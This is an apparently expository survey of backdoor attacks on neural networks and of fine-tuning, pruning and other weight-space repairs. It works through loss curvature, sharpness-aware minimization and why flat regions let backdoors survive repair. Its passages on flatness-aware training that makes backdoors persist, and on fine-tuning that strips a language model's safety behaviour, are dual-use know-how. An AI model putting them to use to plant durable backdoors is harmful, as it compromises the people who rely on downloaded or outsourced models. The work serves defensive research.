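# Flat loss regions and the survival of neural-network backdoors under weight-space repair

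## Backdoors and repairs that change a model's weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. On any other input the network works normally, so a test on ordinary data does not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss (a measure of the network's average error on a set of examples). Someone who suspects a backdoor can therefore try to remove it by changing the weights again, which is called a repair. Some backdoors disappear after a few passes of training on clean data, while others have survived every repair researchers have tried. One proposed explanation is the shape of the loss around the model. If the loss is flat, meaning that it rises little when the weights change by a given amount, a repair may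 change the weights without disturbing the backdoor.

### Training a backdoor into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the standard backdoor attack in *BadNets*. They copied some of the images in a set of handwritten digits, added a trigger (a bright pixel or small bright pattern in the bottom right corner) to each copy, changed the copy's label to one they chose, and trained a network on the mixture. The network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on the original data. On digits with the trigger, it gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time. They did not change the network's architecture; training produced weights that both classified clean digits accurately and responded to the trigger. The same method worked on traffic signs, where a network classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow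 Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Later researchers mostly run this attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. It adds the square to 10% of the training images and labels them all as airplanes (class 0), whatever they show, so the square is a perfectly reliable cue for that label.

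Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Song and colleagues exclude real airplanes, the target class, from the ASR because a perfect model with no backdoor would otherwise score 10%. Their backdoored CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 90.96% and an ASR of 94.51%.

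### Who controls what

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls training and hands over a finished model. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, let the attacker design the trigger, poison the data and set the training schedule, on the grounds that many users pay a provider to train their models or download public ones. A weaker attacker can only add poisoned examples to data that someone else trains on. The defender has the weights and a small clean dataset, often 5% of the original training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, add that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label, and that the model may not contain a backdoor.

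The defender can therefore measure clean accuracy but not ASR. Only the experimenter, who planted the trigger, can check whether the repair worked. A real defender has to choose the strength of the repair and decide when to stop without knowing the ASR, so many published results look better than a defender could count on.

### The main kinds of repair

Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean dataset. Users often do this anyway to adapt a downloaded model to their own task, so a backdoor that cannot survive it is of limited use to an attacker. Its effect depends on which weights the user trains. When Gu and colleagues retrained only the last layers of their traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, fine-tuned every layer of a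 backdoored image encoder, and one pass through the data reduced the ASR from 99.8% to 12.7%.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a repair of the same name (NAD) that uses a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model as a teacher. The original model then trains on the clean data to minimize the ordinary classification error plus a penalty for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's. An attention map here records how strongly each region of the image activates a layer, summed over the layer's channels. A backdoored model's maps concentrate on the trigger, and the teacher's do so less.

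Pruning removes neurons. Gu and colleagues found that their traffic-sign network contained groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning builds on this kind of separation. It deletes the neurons that clean images barely activate, then fine-tunes what remains. If the backdoor and the normal task share neurons, the pruning step removes little of the backdoor.

A defender can also perturb the weights, but random noise does badly. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise to two backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The attacks still succeeded 97% and 91% of the time, while clean accuracy was only 21% and 24%. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) instead searches for harmful perturbations and prunes the neurons most sensitive to them. Path repair, which Zhao and colleagues proposed, trains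 a curve of weights between two models on clean data and keeps a model from the curve's interior.

Li and colleagues compared four of these repairs on six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, each time with 5% of the training data.

| Repair | Clean accuracy, BadNets | ASR, BadNets | Mean ASR, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.65% | 100% | 99.04% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.22% | 17.18% | 37.36% |
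| Fine-pruning | 81.14% | 99.73% | 67.00% |
| Path repair | 80.94% | 4.65% | 25.59% |
| NAD | 81.17% | 4.77% | 7.22% |

The ranking is not settled. Li and colleagues set the weight of NAD's attention penalty separately for each attack. A defender who does not know the attack cannot do this directly, so they suggest raising the weight until clean accuracy falls too far. They also suspect that fine-pruning failed because the last convolutional layer of their small network had few neurons, which the backdoor and the normal task shared. Song and colleagues tested the defenses against BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, where fine-pruning reduced ASR to 2.23% without lowering clean accuracy. NAD reduced ASR to 3.76% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.71 points, while plain fine-tuning reduced ASR to 3.00% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.56 points.

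### Why clean data can remove a backdoor

It is a little odd that fine-tuning works at all. The clean dataset contains no triggered images, so nothing in it tells the model to stop responding to the trigger. The usual explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains further on other data. The clean loss puts no value on the trigger response, so as the weights move to fit the clean data, they can drift away from the values that produced it. Pham and colleagues regard this as the main reason that fine-tuning defences succeed. (Li and colleagues use the same term for something else, the drop in clean accuracy when a model overfits a small clean dataset.)

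A model's weights must change for it to forget a backdoor. According to *Selective Amnesia* (2022), further training on clean data hardly changes the weights of a backdoored model whose clean accuracy is already close to 100%, because its clean loss is so small. The backdoor therefore remains, particularly when the clean dataset is less than a tenth the size of the training set.

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so a larger rate moves the weights further. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor at two rates. Before the repair, its clean accuracy was 91.54% and its ASR was 99.64%. A rate of 0.005 reduced the ASR to 14.08%, and a rate of 0.01 reduced it to 1.79%, with clean accuracy falling to 88.68%. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the ASR was 93.31% after fine-tuning at the lower rate and 3.09% at the higher one.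 An experimenter who tried only the lower rate would have called the GTSRB backdoor persistent, but doubling the rate removed it with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Repair sometimes reduces ordinary performance much more. *When the World Lies* (2026) studies world models, which are networks that predict how an environment responds to actions and on which a controller can train. It fine-tuned a backdoored world model and an honest one with the same settings, then trained a fresh controller on each. At the lowest learning rate, with the full clean dataset, the controller from the backdoored model scored 952.1 on ordinary inputs and 16.9 under the trigger. A rate thirty times higher closed the gap, with scores of 647.8 and 669.5, but the same treatment lowered the score of the honest model's controller from 957.1 to 155.7. With less clean data, the high rate left both controllers near 50.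 The trigger no longer made a difference in that last case, which could be described as removing the backdoor, but no working model was left. Without the honest control, it would be hard to tell how much of the damage came from the repair itself.

Sha and colleagues fine-tune the model while repeatedly switching the learning rate between a high value, meant to make it forget the trigger, and a low value, meant to recover clean accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 BadNets model, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 9.6% within three passes through the data, compared with 22.1% after 100 passes of conventional fine-tuning.

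Fine-tuning on fewer clean images does not always leave a higher ASR. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model on 50 clean images, it had an ASR of only 2.8%, but its clean accuracy had fallen to 46%. With 250 images on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fine-tuning kept clean accuracy at 89% but left an ASR of 63%.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that, for strongly convex losses, fine-tuning on the original clean distribution converges to the clean optimum, so enough of it always removes the backdoor. A larger initial learning rate speeds this up. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, so it does not matter where training starts. This is a strong assumption for deep networks, whose losses have many low points, some of which may keep the backdoor.

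### Two losses over the same weights

The clean loss and the backdoor loss are two functions of the same weights. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, $f_\theta$ for the network, $\ell$ for the error on one example, $x+\Delta$ for an input with the trigger added, and $\hat{y}$ for the attacker's label. Then

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],\qquad L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\Delta),\hat{y})\big].$$

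The backdoor loss is low when the backdoor works. A backdoored model has a low clean loss and a low backdoor loss, and a repair succeeds if it reaches weights where the clean loss is low and the backdoor loss is high. Wei and colleagues write the ideal objective as minimising the clean loss minus the backdoor loss. The defender cannot compute the backdoor loss without the trigger, so plain fine-tuning minimises only the clean loss, and any change in the backdoor loss is a side effect.

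Wei and colleagues looked at this side effect directly. They took models with four different backdoors, fine-tuned each one on all the clean data they had, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure, and drew a straight line from the old weights to the new ones:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{\text{init}}+t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{init}}).$$

Here $t=0$ is the backdoored model and $t=1$ the fine-tuned one. From $t=0$ to $t=1$ the clean loss fell steadily, while the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Further along the same line, past the fine-tuned model towards $t=2$, the backdoor loss rose sharply with little harm to the clean loss. For these models, fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early. The paper's own repair, D3, therefore moves a chosen part of the weights, such as the final layer, as far as possible from its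 starting values while keeping the clean loss under a limit.

Pham and colleagues drew the same kind of line for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and their results match the exception. Along it, the clean loss stayed flat, the backdoor loss rose, and ASR fell nearly to zero. The corner patch on CIFAR-10 is thus one of the easier backdoors to remove by fine-tuning, at least when the attacker trains it in the ordinary way, so a method that makes it persist has had a real effect.

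### Scoring a repair

Most papers report attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy before and after the repair, though both measures can mislead. After the repair, a low ASR with nearly unchanged clean accuracy counts as a successful repair, and a high ASR counts as persistence of the backdoor.

A repaired model with a low ASR can still differ from one that never had a backdoor. Sha and colleagues cut the ASR of a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 7.3% and then trained it on poisoned data again. Its ASR returned to 93.5% within two passes through the data, whereas a clean model needed seven to reach a similar level.

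Measuring clean accuracy only on the main task can miss damage to other tasks. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports this kind of damage in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, after a BadNets attack. Fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a task outside the fine-tuning data, from 63.84% to 52.39%, and on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, from 63.23% to 56.47%.

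Song and colleagues found damage inside the main task too. Overall clean accuracy is an average over classes, and with $C$ classes of equal size, a loss of $\delta$ points in one class lowers the average by only $\delta/C$. Gains in other classes can cancel even that. They therefore compared each class's accuracy before and after repair, across three attacks, six repair methods and three datasets. To choose which version of each repaired model to examine, they kept those with an ASR of at most 10% and took the one with the highest overall accuracy. (The ASR condition is again something that a real defender could not check.)

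A repair can look excellent on ASR and overall clean accuracy while greatly reducing accuracy on a single class. In one case, D3 cut a CIFAR-100 model's ASR to 0.05% and raised its overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions. ANP lowered the overall accuracy of a CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets backdoor by 1.91 points, while the worst class lost 52. In the running example, no class lost more than about 2.6 points on average under plain fine-tuning, but under ANP one of the ten classes lost 15.5 points while overall accuracy fell by 1.2.

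A worst-class loss of a few points could be noise, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and the largest of a hundred noisy differences will be well above zero even if the repair did no harm. Losses of 25 or 50 points are too large to be noise. In ANP's 52-point case, the worst-hit class was the attacker's target, but this was not the general pattern. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that Song and colleagues report, the target class was not the worst-hit class in any repetition, so a defender who learned the target label and checked only that class would usually have missed the largest loss.

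## What it means for a backdoor to lie in a flat region

Whether a backdoor lies in a flat region depends on which loss one measures, how far the weights move, and in which direction, so the same model can be flat under one choice and sharp under another.

### Clean loss, backdoor loss and their mixture

The curvature of a loss in some direction is its second derivative along a straight line in that direction, or how quickly the slope steepens as the weights move. An attacker usually trains on clean and poisoned examples together, so training minimizes neither the clean loss nor the backdoor loss but a mixture of the two. If a fraction $p$ of the examples carry the trigger,

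$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=(1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+p\,L_{\text{bd}}(\theta).$$

The clean and backdoor curvatures combine in the same proportions as the losses. Suppose that $p$ is 10% and that, in some direction, the clean loss has curvature 0 and the backdoor loss has curvature 40. The training loss then has curvature 4, a tenth of the backdoor's, and a defender with only clean data measures 0.

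Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, explain that a loss can be sharp on a subset of the data and still look flat on average over all of it, and they link this pattern to backdoors. Terminology can obscure the pattern. In their analysis, Pham and colleagues call the loss on a training set of both clean and poisoned images the "backdoor loss", so their formulas describe $L_{\text{mix}}$, although their plots show the losses on clean and poisoned images separately.

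It matters which loss is flat. A flat clean loss helps the defender, since a repair such as D3 can then move the weights a long way before clean accuracy suffers. If the backdoor loss is also flat, though, the same move has little effect on the trigger response, which helps the attacker.

### How a repair changes the backdoor loss

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the backdoored model and $d$ the displacement, the difference between the weights after the repair and before it. Consider the backdoor loss along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, $\varphi(t)=L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+t\,d)$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Its slope at the start is $g\cdot d$, where $g$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss, the list of its slopes in each weight. Its second derivative at the start is $d^\top H d$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the backdoor loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. A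 second-order Taylor expansion of $\varphi$ then gives

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+d)-L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\;\approx\; g\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^\top H d .$$

If the displacement has length $r$ and its direction is the unit vector $u$, the right-hand side becomes $r\,(g\cdot u)+\tfrac12\kappa r^2$, where $\kappa=u^\top H u$ is the curvature of the backdoor loss in the direction of the repair.

A backdoor persists when this quantity stays small, which can happen if the displacement is short, the curvature along it is low, or the slope term $g\cdot d$ is close to zero or negative. If the slope term is negative, the repair strengthens the backdoor at first. That could happen if the trigger resembled a natural feature of the target class, so that clean images of the class kept reinforcing the response to the trigger.

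A region is flat in a useful sense only if the loss has low curvature along the displacement. A short displacement does not establish this, because it may only reflect a small learning rate, or a clean loss so low that fine-tuning has almost no gradient to follow, as in the *Selective Amnesia* result. A defender can often correct for either by fine-tuning more aggressively.

The slope term depends on how training ended. If the attacker's training reached a minimum of the mixture loss, the weighted gradients of its two parts cancel there (ignoring any penalty on the size of the weights), so

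$$g=-\frac{1-p}{p}\,g_{\text{clean}} .$$

With 10% poisoning, the backdoor gradient points opposite to the clean gradient and is nine times as long. To first order, a small gradient step on the same clean data therefore raises the backdoor loss by nine times as much as it lowers the clean loss. This is how clean fine-tuning can raise the backdoor loss without any triggered images in its data.

A large network, however, can often fit both kinds of example almost perfectly. Both gradients are then close to zero and the slope term nearly vanishes. If it does, the rise in backdoor loss can't exceed half the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in its steepest direction, times the squared length of the displacement:

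$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+d)-L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\;\lesssim\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert d\rVert^2 .$$

Pham and colleagues use a bound of this form, with the mixture loss in place of the backdoor loss, to explain why their two-stage attack survives fine-tuning. The bound gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for persistence, because a repair need not move in the steepest direction.

### A worked example

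Suppose a backdoored model's backdoor loss and its gradient are both zero, and a repair moves the weights a distance of 0.5. The backdoor loss rises by $\tfrac12\times 40\times 0.5^2=5.0$ if its curvature along the displacement is 40, but by only 0.05 if the curvature is 0.4.

The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. On a single triggered image, a loss of 5.0 therefore means that the probability of the attacker's label has fallen to 0.7% and the backdoor is gone, while a loss of 0.05 leaves the probability at 95% and the backdoor almost unchanged.

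Halving the displacement cuts the rise in loss by three quarters, to 1.25 in the sharp case and 0.0125 in the flat one. This is why a repair's learning rate matters so much in the experiments above.

One can also ask how far the weights can move before the attack fails. Suppose that this happens at a loss of 0.69, where the attacker's label has a probability of one half. The tolerated distance is

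$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.69}{\kappa}},$$

or about 0.19 for a curvature of 40 and 1.86 for a curvature of 0.4. A hundredfold reduction in curvature buys only a tenfold increase in distance.

The threshold of 0.69 is only a convenient approximation. With ten classes, the model can still predict a label whose probability is well below one half, and the average loss does not determine the ASR. An average of 0.7 could mean that every triggered image is near the threshold, or that 14% of them have a loss of 5 and the attack works perfectly on the rest.

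Now give the model two weights, and let the backdoor loss have curvature 40 along the first weight and 0.4 along the second:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}40&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad d=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The repair changes only the second weight, so the loss rises by 0.05. The steep direction, where the curvature is 40, is perpendicular to the displacement and adds nothing to this rise. The bound above still allows a rise of 5.0 because it uses the largest eigenvalue, which is still 40. If the displacement turns ten degrees towards the steep direction, the curvature along it increases to about 1.6 and the loss rises by 0.20, which is four times as much but still far too little to remove the backdoor.

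### Measures of flatness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) sets out the definitions of flatness then in use. One is the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a chosen margin of its lowest value. Two others use the Hessian, taking either its largest eigenvalue or its trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. A fourth is the worst loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. The paper's version divides the rise in loss by one plus the starting loss, which makes little difference when that loss is near zero. Flatness can also be measured by the average loss under random noise in the weights or by the curvature along one chosen direction.

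Near a minimum, second-order approximations relate most of these measures. The largest rise in loss within a distance $\rho$ is about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight raises the loss by $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ on average. The table below applies the measures to the two-weight example.

| Measure | What it captures | Value in the example |
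|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | Curvature in the steepest direction | 40 |
| Trace | Total curvature over all directions | 40.4 |
| Worst loss within a distance of 0.5 | Rise for the most damaging displacement | 5.0 |
| Average loss under noise of typical length 0.5 | Rise for a random displacement | 2.5 |
| Curvature along the repair | Rise for the actual displacement | 0.4, a rise of 0.05 |

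A random displacement often has a sizeable component in the steep direction when there are only two weights, but almost never does in a large network. If we add a million weights in which the backdoor loss has no curvature and keep the length of the noise at 0.5, the average increase in loss drops from 2.5 to about 0.000005, while the largest possible increase remains 5.0. A backdoor can therefore survive nearly all random changes to the weights even when a small step in some direction would destroy it.

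The curvature along the repair is the most relevant of these numbers for persistence, but its value depends on the repair, so an attacker can't know it in advance. Measuring it also takes triggered inputs, which a defender does not have. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only one product of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute without writing out the whole matrix. Plotting the loss along the line from the old weights to the new ones, as Pham and colleagues and Wei and colleagues did, avoids the quadratic approximation.

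### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the training method that most attempts to flatten a backdoor use. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

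Finding the true worst point would be too expensive at every step, so SAM approximates it. Each step has four parts.

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla L(w)$ on a batch of training examples.
2. Take a step of length $\rho$ uphill along that gradient, $\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\nabla L(w)/\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert$. If the loss were linear nearby, this would be the worst point within the distance.
3. Compute the gradient again at the perturbed weights $w+\hat\epsilon$.
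4. Return to $w$ and apply the second gradient there, $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The cost is two gradient computations per step instead of one. Expanding the second gradient shows why the procedure affects curvature:

$$\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)\;\approx\;\nabla L(w)+\rho\,\frac{H\,\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}.$$

The first term is ordinary training. The second term, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, is large when the slope changes quickly along the gradient, and it pushes the weights towards places where the slope changes more slowly.

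Foret and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with no backdoor. At the end of training, the largest eigenvalue was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. By the bound above, a displacement of 0.5 could raise the loss by at most 3.0 without SAM and 0.125 with it. This reduction is large enough to matter if it carries over to a backdoor loss.

When an attacker runs sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, it flattens the loss on the mixture. The loss on the poisoned images alone need not be as flat, because most of the gradient that picks SAM's uphill direction may come from clean images.

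There is also some doubt about whether SAM works through flatness. SAM was designed to improve generalization, meaning accuracy on new data, and the usual explanation for its success was that flat minima generalize better. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies this explanation in small two-layer networks. It proves that flatness implies good generalization in some settings. In others, some of the flattest models generalize badly, and in a subset of those, sharpness-minimizing algorithms still find models that generalize well, so something else about the algorithms must be responsible. Similarly, if a backdoor trained with SAM survives a repair that removes an ordinary one, flatness is a plausible reason. Confirming it would require checking that the curvature of the backdoor loss along the displacement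 decreased and that the displacement did not simply become shorter.

### Rescaling the layers of a network

Dinh and colleagues pointed out a more basic problem with raw curvature. Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLU), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the input to such a unit doubles its output. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the weights in the next layer by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

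The rescaling does change the Hessian, though. Curvature falls by a factor of $\alpha^2$ in the enlarged layer and rises by the same factor in the reduced layer. Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer where the Hessian is not zero, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. They also show that the region of low loss around any such minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer is all zeros, so the volume measure can't distinguish one minimum from another.

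The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose a two-layer network with one weight in each layer has loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero whenever the two weights multiply to 1. The largest eigenvalue is 2 at $(1,1)$, 9.1 at $(3,\tfrac13)$, and about 100 at $(10,\tfrac1{10})$. These three models would be ranked from flat to sharp, although they behave identically on every input, with or without a trigger. The same caution applies to published eigenvalues for backdoored models when the models being compared have layers that differ in scale.

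Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, correct for scale by letting each weight change in proportion to its own size. Their adaptive sharpness is

$$\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\epsilon)-L(w),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_k|).$$

Dividing each component of the perturbation by the size of its weight turns an absolute change into a relative one. Rescaling a weight then multiplies its allowed change by the same factor, so the set of reachable functions and the worst loss stay the same. In the small example, if each weight can change by up to 10%, the product $w_1w_2$ can reach 1.21 and the loss 0.022, both at $(1,1)$ and at $(3,\tfrac13)$. If each weight can instead change by up to 0.1 in absolute terms, the worst loss is 0.022 at $(1,1)$ and 0.059 at $(3,\tfrac13)$.

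Kwon and colleagues also tested whether plain or adaptive sharpness better predicts the generalization gap, the difference between loss on new data and loss on the training data. They trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, plain sharpness scored 0.174 and adaptive sharpness 0.636. When only weight decay varied, plain sharpness scored $-0.297$, so it tended to rank the networks in the wrong order, while adaptive sharpness scored 0.534. This fits the rescaling argument, since weight decay acts directly on the size of the weights. These results are about generalization, and a measure that predicts it well may not predict whether a backdoor persists.

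The scale of a model's weights can affect whether a backdoor persists. Rescaling the model and the displacement together leaves $d^\top H d$ unchanged, so the expansion still holds, but ordinary fine-tuning does not rescale its displacement to match. Enlarging a layer by a factor of $\alpha$, and shrinking the next to compensate, divides the first layer's gradient by $\alpha$, when an equivalent repair would need a step $\alpha$ times larger. At the same learning rate, fine-tuning then changes that layer's contribution to the function by a factor of $\alpha^2$ less, and the next layer's by a factor of $\alpha^2$ more. Two models with identical behaviour can thus respond differently to the same repair. Raw sharpness partly reflects this difference, while adaptive sharpness removes it by design. Adaptive sharpness is better for comparing models, but it can't replace running the repair. Fisher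 information, which measures how strongly the model's outputs depend on each weight, can also set the size of each weight's perturbation, and some attempts to train durable backdoors use it.

### Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

The expansion describes the loss near the backdoored model, and a successful repair may move the weights well outside that neighbourhood. On most of Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning lines, for example, the backdoor loss rose sharply only beyond the fine-tuned model. If the gradient is zero, the quadratic approximation predicts that the rise in loss quadruples when the distance doubles, so a rise near zero at the fine-tuned model would still be small at twice the distance.

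When a model is very confident, its cross-entropy loss is nearly flat locally but can rise steeply farther away. In a two-class model, let the margin be the score for the attacker's label minus the score for the other label. If the attacker's label has probability $q$, the second derivative of its loss with respect to the margin is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.001 at 99.9%. If a repair reduces the margin until the probability falls from 99.9% to 50%, a second-order expansion at the starting point predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.03. The true rise is 0.69, more than twenty times as much.

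A model with an ASR near 100% usually predicts the attacker's target with high confidence. The backdoor loss is then near its minimum, so its curvature at the attacker's weights may be tiny even if the loss rises sharply a short distance away. SAM's worst loss within a radius, the loss under weight noise and a plot of the loss along the repair path are less affected because they all use finite steps.

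Tan and colleagues also consider models in a flat but narrow pocket, where a single perturbation may miss the sharp regions nearby. Their directional sharpness measure applies a short sequence of SAM-style perturbations on random batches and records the sharpness after each one. The values should stay steady for a model in a wide flat region and rise for one in a narrow pocket. Tan and colleagues report that this measure flags backdoored models that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness miss. However, it needs the training data, which the defender does not have in the usual threat model.

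### Measuring width with noise in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured flatness over much larger distances. They moved the weights of models with seven or eight billion parameters in random directions and recorded scores, instead of a loss, on tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. The tasks covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety (here, refusing harmful requests).

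The scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsed, and different random directions gave nearly the same curve. Chen and colleagues call the region of constant scores a basin and define its width by how much noise the model tolerates. A model has a $\sigma$-basin on a task if adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight lowers its average score by no more than a small tolerance. For the safety task on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, they tested enough directions to conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the score unchanged at $\sigma=0.01$.

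The edges are sharp partly because the score counts each answer as right or wrong. The landscape was smooth under measures based on the probability of the right answer. A model can become steadily less confident while its answers stay the same, then change them over a short distance in weight space. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because models inside the basin often worded their answers differently and still reached the right result. ASR is also a right-or-wrong score, so we should expect it to stay high and then drop suddenly even where the backdoor loss rises smoothly.

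Noise width says little about the worst direction. Moving the same models a small distance in the most damaging direction destroyed all their abilities. The study's own theorem allows a comparison. It limits how far any fine-tuning can reduce the score, if one adds noise to the weights before and after:

$$\text{score after}\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{score before})-\frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

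where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety task, Chen and colleagues established a basin with $\sigma=0.003$ and an average score under noise of at least 0.9. With those numbers, the guarantee drops to 0.5 once the displacement reaches a length of about 0.004. Yet the random noise itself, spread over some seven billion weights, has a length of about 250. The model tolerates random changes tens of thousands of times longer than any change that the theorem covers in every direction.

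Fine-tuning lies somewhere between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the displacements from three kinds of fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, scaled them to the same length as the random displacements, and measured the scores along each.

- Towards an official variant of the model, which they treat as fine-tuned on similar data, the landscape looked like the random case.
- Towards a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the basin was narrower and its sides steeper.
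- Towards a model fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

Of these, the harmful fine-tuning is most like the repair a defender wants, because it removes one trained behaviour and leaves the rest.

Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the basin during pre-training. They added random noise with $\sigma=0.01$ to the weights of a 127-million-parameter language model and computed each gradient at the noisy weights. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, this model lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with SAM or continuous dropout. They conjecture that benign fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise, because such fine-tuning aims to improve the model and noise does not.

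The experiments did not include backdoors, and the conjecture seems a poor fit for them. Benign fine-tuning should help preserve mathematical or coding ability if its data exercise similar skills. But if the trigger never appears in those data, nothing in the training helps preserve the response to it, and at a minimum of the mixture loss the clean gradient pushes directly against that response. A backdoor could therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still disappear after a short displacement in the direction that reduces the clean loss.

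## Whether ordinary backdoors lie in sharp regions, and repairs built on that idea

Ordinary backdoors are those an attacker plants by training on clean and poisoned data together, with no special effort to make them last. Several repairs start from the claim that a model with such a backdoor sits in a sharper minimum than a benign model (one that never had a backdoor), and that moving it to a flatter place removes the backdoor. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, supported the claim with curvature measurements and built a repair on it.

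### Eigenvalues of benign, backdoored and repaired models

Karim and colleagues trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and computed the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian over all its weights. Their attacks included BadNets, Blend (which mixes a fixed picture faintly into the whole image), Trojan (which also uses a fixed trigger) and Dynamic (whose trigger varies with the image). The largest eigenvalues for these four backdoored models were 573.8, 715.5, 616.3 and 564.2, compared with 20.1 for the benign model. The table gives results for the Trojan model in three repair attempts, each using about 500 clean images.

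| Model | Largest eigenvalue | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 20.1 | 0% | 95.21% |
| Backdoored | 616.3 | 100% | 89.57% |
| Last layer fine-tuned, ordinary gradient descent | 613.0 | 96.25% | 87.36% |
| All layers fine-tuned, ordinary gradient descent | 3.41 | 3.78% | 82.18% |
| Last layer fine-tuned, natural gradient | 2.74 | 2.64% | 84.21% |

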